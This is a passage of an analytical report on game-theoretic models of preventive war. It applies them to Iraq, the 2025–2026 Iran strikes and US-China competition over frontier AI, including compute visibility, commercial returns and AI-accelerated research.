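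The model's payoffs suggest a different answer. The deterrer makes all the offers, so an innocent target gets 0.1 in each period whether or not the deterrer attacks, and gains nothing by proving its innocence. This answer fits Saddam's case less well, because he lost his government in the war. If the model gave the target more from peace than from war, Lake's puzzle would return, unless the target could not supply the proof.

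The disagreement over the costs of the war is harder to resolve. Lake argues that the administration measured success only by Saddam's removal and failed to consider the anarchy that followed, perhaps deliberately, because a realistic estimate would have lost it public support. In the model, C is the true cost of war. If leaders acted on a badly mistaken figure, the formulas may still describe their decision, but they do not explain where the figure came from.

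Debs and Monteiro reply that misperceptions were not necessary for the war and therefore did not cause it. They note that support for the invasion went well beyond the White House, and that people still disagreed ten years later about whether a President Gore would also have invaded. But even if rational leaders could have started the war, these leaders may have started it for other reasons. As Lake argues, a rational model that predicts a preventive war may still be the wrong model for the case.

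### Iran

Iran is a later test of the theory, because Debs and Monteiro published their view of a strike there long before anyone launched one. In 2013 they judged that a preventive war against Iran was not desirable. Its nuclear sites were deep underground or near cities, so even a limited attack would be costly, and it would probably not end the programme, which might continue with more intensity. They also expected an Iranian bomb to change relatively little, because the United States already had limited options against Iran and both it and Israel had strong nuclear deterrents. A critic in Washington Monthly asked how a strike on a few nuclear facilities could cost too much if invading and occupying Iraq for years had not.

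Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. That March, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Just Security reported that President Trump dismissed this conclusion and said Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. Their claims were partly about different things, since Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium and could have moved toward a weapon much faster than a country starting from nothing, whether or not its leaders had decided to build one.

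The evidence mostly supports the prediction that the strikes would have only a brief effect. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, reported by Fortune (2025), found the centrifuges largely intact and at least some of the enriched uranium moved out before the attack. The bombs had damaged the entrance to the deeply buried plant at Fordow without destroying the halls below. Officials soon made more optimistic claims, but later estimates of the delay were still modest. According to Middle East Eye, citing Reuters, American agencies thought that Iran had needed three to six months to produce a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco 2026) put the time at nine months before the strikes and a year afterwards. These figures imply that the attack delayed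 Iran by three to nine months.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first ended. Two months into it, the American estimate of the time Iran would need had not changed. Most attacks had hit conventional military targets, although Israel struck some nuclear ones. The repeated model predicts that a deterrer whose strikes wear off quickly will face the same decision again, but it is not clear that Iran had recovered by February. Newswav's *US intelligence memo says Trump’s extended Iran war has done little to* reports that Gabbard told the Senate in March that there was no evidence of an attempt to rebuild the bombed facilities. She left that finding out of her spoken statement and, when a senator asked why, said she had run out of time, according to Asianet Newsable.

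If Gabbard was right, the programme did not intensify in the months after the first strikes, though Debs and Monteiro thought it might. But Gabbard's finding could not settle the matter, because nobody was inspecting the sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June 2025, just before the bombing. In November 2026 inspectors had still not seen it. The agency "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access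 as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that it can no longer establish how much there is or where.

Debs and Monteiro's model omits this effect because it treats signal quality as fixed and lets a strike change only how long the target must wait before investing again. The strikes on Iran caused a short delay, but they ended inspections at the sites that mattered most and so left the attackers with much worse information. In the repeated example, a fall in signal quality from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the concession needed to secure peace from about 0.035 to 0.23 per period. The deterrer would not concede that much even if a strike caused no delay. If strikes also reduced signal quality in the model, preventive strikes would probably be less attractive, and peace after them harder to restore.

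The model explains why suspicion mattered better than it explains the decision to go to war. A lack of evidence of rebuilding did not protect Iran, because finding no evidence does little to reassure a deterrer that can't see the sites. Bas and Coe's version fits better still, since the dispute was over how far a known programme had advanced. It is also difficult to call the 2025 strikes a mistaken preventive war, because Debs and Monteiro's target either invests in the new capability or does not, while Iran had invested heavily in the ability to build a weapon but, on the American assessment, was not building one.

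The wars themselves are harder to reconcile with Debs and Monteiro's judgement that the cost exceeded the benefit. In their theory, a strike that delays a programme only briefly can be worthwhile if the power shift is large enough. In the repeated example, attacking a known programme is worthwhile even if the target can try again in the next period. The case against striking Iran therefore depended on their estimates of E and C, which the two governments evidently did not share. Perhaps the expected cost of attacking Iran had fallen by 2025, or Israel feared an Iranian bomb more than Debs and Monteiro assumed. But if anyone can adjust these estimates after a war to make it look worthwhile, the theory has explained very little.

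The 2026 war also had aims beyond the nuclear programme. When the war began, Trump said that Iran could "soon" have missiles able to reach the United States, although a 2025 government assessment had put that years away, as Sherman (2026) noted. Price and Jalonick (2026) reported that the National Intelligence Council had concluded in February that military intervention was unlikely to change the regime. As in Iraq, leaders went to war against the advice of at least some of their own analysts. The model treats the state as a single decision-maker with one estimate of the danger, so it cannot explain why a president and his intelligence agencies would disagree about it, or why the president's estimate would prevail.

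## Responses short of war

In the models discussed so far, a threatened state either fights a decisive war or accepts its rival's rise. The 12-day campaign against Iran in June 2025 fits neither case, because it damaged the country's nuclear programme but left the government in place. Governments can also bomb a single site, drag out negotiations or restrict trade, as with export controls on advanced chips. If they can do any of this, the speed of a power shift depends on the choices of both states.

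### Limited attacks

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) uses "hassling" to mean limited force that curbs a rival's rise so that the two states can keep bargaining. In 2007, for example, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days.

Hassling, the use of limited strikes to slow a rival's rise, can prevent a war if the declining state would accept a somewhat smaller shift in power. In the earlier example, fighting was worth 11.2 to the declining state. Waiting was worth less than that if its rival's chance of winning rose by 30 percentage points, but 1.2 more if it rose by 20. If limited strikes could hold the rise to 20 points, the declining state would prefer them to war as long as they reduced its payoff by less than 1.2.

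In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the size of the power shift in a laboratory bargaining game, which Tingley had not done, and found fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller.

The benefit of hassling is less obvious when the rising state chooses how much to invest. In Schram's model it invests openly, and the declining state then goes to war, accepts the investment or hassles. Cutting the rising state's chance of winning by *h* costs the declining state *h*²/*F*, where *F* measures how good it is at hassling. Later strikes cost more than early ones, so it does best to cut that chance by *F*/2. The rising state foresees this and invests as much as it can without provoking a war. Before any hassling, this investment raises its chance of winning by the two sides' combined cost of war plus *F*/4.

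If a war costs each side 0.1 and the declining state cannot hassle, the rising state adds 20 points to its chance of winning. If *F* is 0.4, the rising state invests enough to add 30 points and the strikes remove 20, so the shift is 10 points, half as large. The declining state is no better off, because it gains 0.1 from the smaller shift but loses 0.1 by carrying out the strikes. The rising state is 0.1 worse off. There would have been no war in either case, so the ability to hassle only adds waste.

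Hassling can also cause a war if the rising state does not know how good its rival is at it. Suppose the rising state thinks there is an 80% chance that *F* is 0.2 and a 20% chance that it is 0.1. It does best to add 22.5 points, which even the worse hassler would tolerate. Now suppose the rival visibly improves, so that both possible values of *F* double. The rising state now does better to add 30 points, even though the better hassler would respond with strikes and the worse one would go to war. The improvement therefore raises the risk of war from zero to 20%. Neither kind of rival gains from the improvement, and the better hassler loses the small advantage it had from the rising state's caution.

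Schram applies this to Saddam Hussein, whose failure to prove his innocence puzzled Lake. After the 1998 bombing, Saddam could reasonably have expected that obstructing inspectors would probably bring nothing worse than more bombing. If the United States had been bad at limited strikes, he might have feared an invasion more and been more open. Schram offers this as a possible explanation for why Saddam took the risk. It is plausible, but Schram does not show that Saddam reasoned this way.

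Being better at hassling can also hurt the declining state by making its response more predictable. A rising state may invest cautiously when it is unsure how the declining state will respond, and a declining state known to prefer limited strikes loses that benefit. Better hassling does not always hurt, since a state that could destroy every programme at almost no cost might deter rising states from starting one. Schram doubts that many states could become that capable.

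### Honest signals and deliberate delay

In Schram's model the rising state is unsure about its rival's abilities, but more often the declining state is unsure what its rival wants. A hostile state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, so its cooperation seems to be no evidence of good intentions. Yoder describes this as the conventional wisdom in *The Uncertainty of Decline*, and *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) proposes a way around it. If the declining state adopts limited containment, a hostile riser has less reason to pretend to be friendly.

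Suppose a hostile rising state could gain 2 by acting aggressively now, or 5 by behaving well until it is strong. It will behave well, and its declining rival will learn nothing about its aims. If containment reduces the later gain to 1.5, the hostile state will act now, so a state that still cooperates probably has aims compatible with its rival's. In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to avert preventive war even when the coming power shift is large. States with compatible goals still compete a little, because some competition is needed to reveal those goals. Preventive war remains rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own.

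In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder combine this idea with hassling. Only the rising state knows its own aims. It chooses how far to challenge its rival, and the rival can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. Because the rival has limited responses available, war does not occur in the model, and a friendly riser can show its aims by holding back. This contradicts the argument that states often fight mistaken preventive wars against rivals with no hostile intent. It also contrasts with Schram's earlier result that better hassling could make war more likely. The riser's aims are private in this model, while the decliner's abilities are private in the earlier one, so the effect of limited force may depend on which is harder to judge.

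A rising state with something to hide can also stall negotiations. In August 1903 Japan and Russia began negotiating over Manchuria, and Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays. After months of this, Japan decided that Russia was using the time to build up its forces, and went to war in 1904. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) models the difficulty Japan faced. Some delays are unavoidable, and a rising state can hide a deliberate delay among them.

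In Dong's model, one state is either rising or static, and its opponent does not know which. Only a rising state gains strength during a delay. Suppose, using Dong's illustrative values, that the delay would raise what a rising state could get by fighting from 0.35 to 0.75. Waiting is worth 0.34 to the opponent if the other state is rising and 0.66 if it is static, while fighting is worth 0.5 in both cases. The opponent therefore fights if it thinks the other state is more likely rising than static.

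Suppose the opponent initially sees a 25% chance that the state is rising, and that unavoidable causes delay 45% of talks. A rising state always stalls, while a static one never stalls on purpose. A delay then raises the opponent's estimate to only 43%, so the opponent waits, and the rising state completes its rise without any risk of war. If the opponent could tell deliberate delays from unavoidable ones, the rising state would be afraid to stall and would grow stronger only when something else delayed the talks.

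If the initial suspicion is 40%, hiding the cause of a delay has the opposite effect. The delay raises suspicion to 60% and the opponent attacks, though it would have waited if it could see that the delay was unavoidable. In a longer version of the game, stalling also becomes less convincing with time. If a rising state has a 20% chance of completing its rise in each round, an initial suspicion of 25% grows to 37% after one delay, 51% after two and 65% after three.

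Dong contrasts the Russian case with Japan's Twenty-One Demands on China in 1915. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded ill health and had his staff serve tea and cigarettes through weeks of three-hour meetings, while China leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. Japan went on negotiating because it thought the war in Europe would keep other powers out. By May, opposition abroad had forced Japan to drop its harshest demands.

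Both cases fit the model, but they are only two, and it is easier in hindsight to see that Japan should have been suspicious in 1915. Broader evidence also supports the model. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, the dissertation that contains the delay model, measures states' uncertainty about future military power and finds that large expected shifts raise the risk of war less when that uncertainty is greater.

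### Keeping the prize small

A rising state can also make an attack less profitable by reducing what the attacker would win. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) model two states that bargain over the gains from a shared market. The rising state can remove a trade barrier at no cost, which would enlarge the market for both. If the states fight a trade war or a military one, the winner takes the market. The barrier does not affect the power shift, so the rising state's only reason to keep it is to reduce what the declining state could win.

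Suppose an open market yields 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and each side loses 1 if they fight. The declining state's chance of winning will fall from 70% to 60% after the first period. With an open market, fighting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so it fights. If a barrier removes a tenth of the market's value, fighting is worth only 0.7 × 9 − 1 = 5.3 and waiting is worth up to 0.9 + 4.5 = 5.4, so peace is possible. The rising state keeps the barrier because it gets 4.6 by doing so, but only 2 if it opens the market and is attacked. Once its power has risen, it no longer risks attack and removes the barrier. Together, the two states lose a tenth of one period's gains by keeping the peace this way.

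The barrier prevents war at so little economic cost because Liu and Wen assume that a war would make it permanent. If the winner could open the market afterwards, fighting would be worth 5.93 and the declining state would attack despite the barrier. Liu and Wen reply that war need only make open trade sufficiently less likely, not impossible. That assumption may be reasonable for a trade war between two large economies, but it is less so for a conqueror who can rewrite the loser's laws.

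Liu and Wen's main case is trade between the United States and China. Before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, high trade barriers made its market less valuable to fight over. After China opened up, trade grew enormously, and the United States began a trade war in 2018. Liu and Wen also argue that opening the market sped up China's rise and that the expected cost of confronting China fell. Either change could explain the trade war without the barriers' effect on the market's value. And if opening the market made China stronger, keeping it closed would have slowed China's growth, an option the model rules out by treating the power shift as exogenous.

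### Growth that a rival holds back

In the standard models, a rising state has no reason to start a war, because it will get better terms by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a stronger state can remove this reason to wait by holding back the weaker state's growth.

In this model, the weaker state, the challenger, decides how much to invest in its economy. The stronger state, the hegemon, can use tariffs, sanctions and control over resources to take part of what the challenger produces, and it cannot commit not to do so. The challenger therefore invests less than it otherwise would, which economists call a hold-up problem. This underinvestment makes peace wasteful, which it never is in Fearon's and Powell's models of bargaining over a fixed good.

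Suppose an investment of *I* produces goods worth 2√*I*. A state that kept everything would invest 1, produce 2 and be left with 1. A challenger with a 30% chance of winning a war can hold on to only 30% of any additional output, so it invests 0.09 and produces 0.6. That leaves 0.51 for the two states together, and the hold-up problem has cost 0.49. In the two-period version of the game, war occurs if

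δ × (output lost through underinvestment) > (1 + δ) × (cost of war to both sides per period),

where the lost output is net of the cost of investing. If the discount factor is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1 per period, the left side is 0.44 and the right side is 0.38, so they fight. If the challenger could expect a 50% chance of winning in the second period, it would invest more, the loss would fall to 0.25, and they would stay at peace.

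A challenger whose chance of winning is rising from 20% to 30% will still end up at war, since what matters is how weak it will be next period. The war has to come before the rise, because once the challenger is strong enough to fight well, it can get good terms without fighting. The mathematics shows only that no settlement satisfies both states, not which one attacks. The hegemon would also gain by conquering the challenger and investing its resources efficiently, so the claim that the weaker side starts such wars rests on historical evidence.

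Monteiro and Debs use as examples Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 and Germany's declaration of war four days later. Both countries were much weaker than the United States but gaining on it. Japan's economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, and Germany's grew from 31% to 43% between 1929 and 1938. These figures overstate the rise somewhat, because the Depression shrank the American economy after 1929.

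Japan depended on the United States for much of its oil. On 24 July 1941 it began advancing into Southeast Asia to secure its own resources, and the United States responded by cutting off oil sales. Japan could then accept economic decline or fight a far stronger country. The case clearly shows how pressure on a weaker state can lead to war, but it is less clear that Japan was still rising when it attacked. After the embargo it expected to decline, so the standard models could explain the attack as an ordinary preventive war. Monteiro and Debs would answer that those models leave out the cause of the expected decline, which was American policy.

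Germany fits less well. It relied heavily on American credit, receiving 27 billion marks in private loans between 1921 and 1931 while paying 19.1 billion in reparations. When the loans stopped, its economy collapsed, and a third of its workers were unemployed when Hitler took office. But American lenders stopped because of conditions in the United States, and no government was trying to hold Germany back. President Roosevelt later offered Hitler freer trade in return for a promise not to attack a list of countries. Monteiro and Debs say that the United States could not have bound itself to that policy. Hitler's plans for conquest in eastern Europe were reason enough to refuse the offer, however, and they accept that economic motives were only part of the cause.

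In Debs and Monteiro's 2014 model, the good in dispute has a fixed size, so a target that is deterred from arming has nothing to gain by fighting instead. If staying weak also means staying poor, the target does have something to gain by fighting. In that case, export controls or sabotage that would be peaceful in Debs and Monteiro's model could provoke a war, especially if they hold back the target's whole economy rather than a single weapons programme.

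In Liu and Wen's model, waste discourages the declining state from attacking because a war would make the waste permanent, whereas in Monteiro and Debs's it encourages war because victory would end the waste. Liu and Wen think that China's entry into the WTO made a trade war more likely by making the market more valuable. Monteiro and Debs, writing in 2018, thought that China's membership helped to keep the peace because it made restricting Chinese trade more costly for the United States. The tariffs that began that year contradicted their expectation that this cost would restrain Washington, but not their forecast of peace.

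## Is the growth of AI capability a choice or a given?

Tariffs slow a rival's whole economy, while export controls on advanced chips target one source of its strength, its progress in AI. The effect of such pressure depends on whether AI progress is a given or a choice. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a state's rise in power is a given, and a large rise leads to war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government chooses whether to build up its power, and a credible threat can deter it from starting.

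Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of firms, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build these systems. They improve their models by adding compute, the processing power used to train and run them, and by finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute.

Debs and Monteiro assume that only one side has a programme, that a single government invests in it, and that the investment takes a period to finish and brings in nothing until then. AI fits some of these assumptions much better than others. If no threat that the rival would carry out could change the investor's decision, the models can treat the resulting rise in power as a given, like economic growth, even though the investor chose it.

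### Firms invest, and governments steer only in part

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that in the United States, companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. The government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. By comparison, Microsoft and three other technology giants plan to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

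In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The Trump administration instead promised to dismantle regulatory barriers, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). That is also a choice, but it lets firms set the pace of AI development.

A rival may not care whether the government or a private company decides how AI develops. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power, although a private company had built it. Patell and Guest add that the government could buy strategic capabilities from firms that remain independent, and that rivals might believe firms and the government are closely linked even when they are not. Those links are growing. According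 to Huxiu, Google has agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 came with a ban on military use.

Private investment weakens deterrence because a firm does not count the losses its government would suffer in an attack. Suppose an AI project earns a firm 0.05 more than it costs, but an attack would make the firm's government lose 0.1 that it would otherwise have kept. A government that owned the project would cancel it. The firm goes ahead, and war follows unless the government stops the project. Growth that comes from many such decisions looks to a rival much like economic growth.

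AI progress is more of a choice than economic growth is, because a government could order a handful of firms to stop training larger models but cannot order its economy to stop growing. To stop them, though, it would have to overrule people who profit from continuing.

### An investment that pays for itself

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a weapons programme costs money and brings no return until it is finished, but an AI system can earn money from customers much earlier. The following extension of their two-period game is this report's own.

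Suppose the chance to invest comes once, at the start. The target pays *k* and collects a commercial return *b* before the deterrer can strike. Everything else stays the same. If the deterrer attacks, the target gets

−*k* + *b* + *w*₀ + δ*w*₀,

and if the target holds back, it gets *w*₀ + δ*w*₀. It therefore invests whenever *b* is greater than *k*, even if it is sure that an attack will follow. The return does not affect the deterrer's own comparison, so the deterrer attacks if E is greater than C, as before. War with full information occurs if

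*b* > *k* and E > C.

The earlier example, in which a programme earned 0.15 and cost 0.1, is one case of this. The second condition would determine the outcome if the capability arrived by itself. An investment that covers its cost before any strike is effectively a given, so the target's freedom not to invest no longer keeps the peace.

A smaller return also matters when the target can hide its investment. If the deterrer attacks only on evidence, the target holds back if

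(1 − *s*)E ≤ *k* − *b*,

where *s* is again the signal quality. With E at 0.45 and *k* at 0.1, the share of programmes that the deterrer has to detect rises quickly with the return:

| Return before any strike | Net cost to the target | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.15 | a gain of 0.05 | no level is enough |

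In the last row, the deterrer needs no evidence to know that the target is investing, and it attacks whenever E exceeds C. War is then never mistaken, but it is certain rather than likely.

Suppose the return of 0.15 comes in evenly over the first period. The target then breaks even two thirds of the way through, so the deterrer can still deter it by threatening to strike before that point.

Both sides would prefer a deal to this war. The target needs only 0.05 to make up for the lost profit, and the deterrer would save 0.2. But once the target has given up its chance to run the programme, the deterrer has no reason to compensate it. The target could instead keep the business and give up most of the military gain. If the programme raised its war payoff only to 0.3, E would be 0.18, less than C, and the deterrer would let it go ahead. The target would then get 0.42, compared with 0.24 from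 the full programme and a war. This works only if the target can separate the commercial use from the military one and the deterrer can check that it has.

Whether AI investment meets the first condition depends on whether the input is hardware or algorithms. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier firms, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, but revenue is not profit, and a new data centre earns back its cost over a long working life. An attack soon after it opened would destroy most of the return, so *b* is probably well below *k* for the newest hardware. A better algorithm that runs on chips a firm already owns costs little and can start earning almost at once. Threats should therefore affect decisions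 to build new hardware more than decisions to improve the use of existing hardware.

### How long a rival has

In Debs and Monteiro's game, the delay between investing in a capability and having it prevents war only if the deterrer can notice the investment and strike in time. A data centre needs a site, a power supply and many chips before it can train anything. A training run, the long computation that produces a new model, needs only hardware that already exists. A better algorithm is ready once researchers have tested it. A rival therefore has the most time to respond to construction and very little time to respond to a new algorithm.

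Fast progress also makes each month of delay more damaging to the rival. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length has recently doubled about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in the original estimate. A rival that took a year to detect a programme, debate it and prepare an attack would face systems able to do tasks about ten times as long, or about three times as long at the older rate. The tasks all involve coding, which AI firms focus on, so military usefulness may grow at a different speed.

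An attack that comes late also destroys less. Bombs can wreck a data centre, but engineers keep what they know, and copies of a trained model can sit on other machines. With the usual numbers, the target invests even if an attack is certain, provided more than 22% of its gain would survive, and the deterrer attacks if less than 56% would. Between these figures the two states fight despite having full information, as they do when an attack has a moderate chance of failing. More of a state's progress survives an attack when more of it rests on algorithms.

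### What a rival can see

Compute is the easiest input to see from outside. A large data centre takes up land and draws a lot of power, and chip suppliers know how many chips they have sold. But a rival that finds a data centre still doesn't know whether it is being used to serve customers, train a new model or support the army. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Nuclear technology has observable infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, whereas the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets.

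A rival that judged Anthropic's progress by its compute would also have missed a major acceleration in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

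Most of the other evidence is unavailable. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A firm that showed exactly how fast it was moving, and why, would help its competitors catch up, just as Fearon's state would weaken its secret plan of attack by revealing it. Even a government that wanted to reassure a rival about the pace of its AI industry would have to give up some of its lead.

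Public summaries are a poor substitute for full risk reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the same private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the firm's early-warning threshold.

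Outsiders can learn little even from the firms' products. Judging only by public models, someone could argue that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and that the pace otherwise didn't change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this argument fails once unreleased internal models are included.

Signal quality therefore varies with the capability. For a new data centre it may well exceed the 78% that deters in the example. An algorithm is easier to hide and cheaper, and cheap capabilities need detection of about 96%, which no intelligence service is likely to reach for ideas that a few people can carry in their heads. Bas and Coe's second model often fits AI better than a game in which the programme itself is secret, because both leading states know that the other is investing but not how far it has got. Rendall and colleagues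 write that AI "escapes easy counting". Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

### Steps that look like jumps

In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, a sudden jump in power is dangerous because concessions can't keep pace with it, as they can with gradual change. Public measures of AI show jumps. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index in September 2026, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line, released more than seven months earlier.

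This jump is much smaller than it looks. Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also stood at 53, so Argon let Google catch up with OpenAI but not pass it. Argon was also available only to selected users at first. Periodic releases make steady internal progress look like a series of jumps, and the task lengths that METR tracks follow a fairly regular exponential curve.

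Steady progress in capability could still produce a jump in power. A model only slightly better than the last one at finding software flaws might be the first to get through a particular defence. Some writers expect crossing a threshold of this kind to give an actor a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They regard the possibility as very uncertain. But a rival that cannot see inside the laboratories has to allow for a threshold it would not notice until someone had crossed it.

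### Growth that feeds itself

Unlike armies, AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The most detailed evidence available comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their main finding was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

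The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research problems often lack.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with humans still involved. By 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

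METR and Google may both have been right in October. Anthropic and Google are different firms, and AI can speed up many tasks without speeding up the whole process much if some step still depends on people. If half of a researcher's time went to work that AI could not help with, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, and Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests that Google's October finding was already going out of date. A foreign government would have had trouble telling from these statements whether Google's AI progress was speeding up further progress.

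*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of how the loop works. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The paper treats a model's overall capability as depending on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the present boost at tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic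 staff informally report.

Growth in AI capability remains partly a choice even when it feeds itself, because it depends on machines that someone owns and can switch off. By the same arithmetic, if a government cut the compute available for experiments to a quarter of its current level, algorithmic progress would halve even with the same number of AI researchers.

The decision to switch them off gets harder each year, however. At the new pace, Anthropic would give up about two years of old-style progress by stopping for one. The commercial-return extension shows how an early choice can turn into a given. Suppose an AI project costs 0.1 and earns 0.05 before any strike. The next generation costs twice as much and earns three times as much, and so does the one after that. Suppose also that E grows from 0.15 to 0.3 and then 0.6, while C stays at 0.2:

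| Generation | Cost | Return before a strike | E | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | The deterrer would not fight, so the target invests |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | The threat is credible and deters the target |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | The threat is credible, but the target invests anyway |

The deterrer's threat works only in the second generation. In the first, the shift is too small to fight over, and by the third the project pays for itself. If the deterrer does not recognise the second generation when it arrives, it loses its chance to deter the programme. These numbers are illustrative, and a deterrer that foresaw all three generations might threaten war over the first. But the sequence matches the order in which governments are likely to learn about AI, since the military effect becomes obvious only after the business is already large.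 According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. In that case the second generation might not last long enough for the deterrer to act.

### When both states rise

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer has no programme of its own. The United States and China both have AI industries, so each is both a target and a deterrer, and the power shift depends on how far one pulls ahead of the other. Suppose one state's AI would raise its war payoff from 0.1 to 0.6 if its rival did nothing, and the rival's own programme cancels three fifths of that gain. E then falls from 0.45 to 0.18, which is less than the cost of war, so neither attacks. But both have paid for AI that mostly offsets the other's.

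The AI race may not be symmetrical. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Patell and Guest think the United States might get powerful AI well before anyone else, because a small lead can grow into a large one if the leader's better AI also does AI research. This feedback matters more for this question than the pace of progress, since two rivals that speed up equally stay level.

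A preventive attack is harder to provoke when the state pulling ahead is already the stronger one. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the good. Fighting is worth 0.56 to it now and would be worth 0.8 if AI made victory certain. With a discount factor of 0.9, E cannot exceed 0.216, barely more than the 0.2 cost of war. In the two-period game, the weaker state therefore accepts any rise that leaves it more than about a 2% chance of winning. If the advantage lasted for many periods, a smaller rise would be enough to provoke an attack. This helps explain why writers who fear a preventive war over AI talk about a decisive and permanent advantage instead of an ordinary lead. Espionage could also shorten any lead, as some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect, and a short lead gives the rival less reason to attack.

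### Which model fits which input

No single model covers all of this, but each fits some part of AI development:

| What is growing | How it meets the assumptions | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chip supply not yet built | Costly, slow and visible, with a late return | Debs and Monteiro with visible investment |
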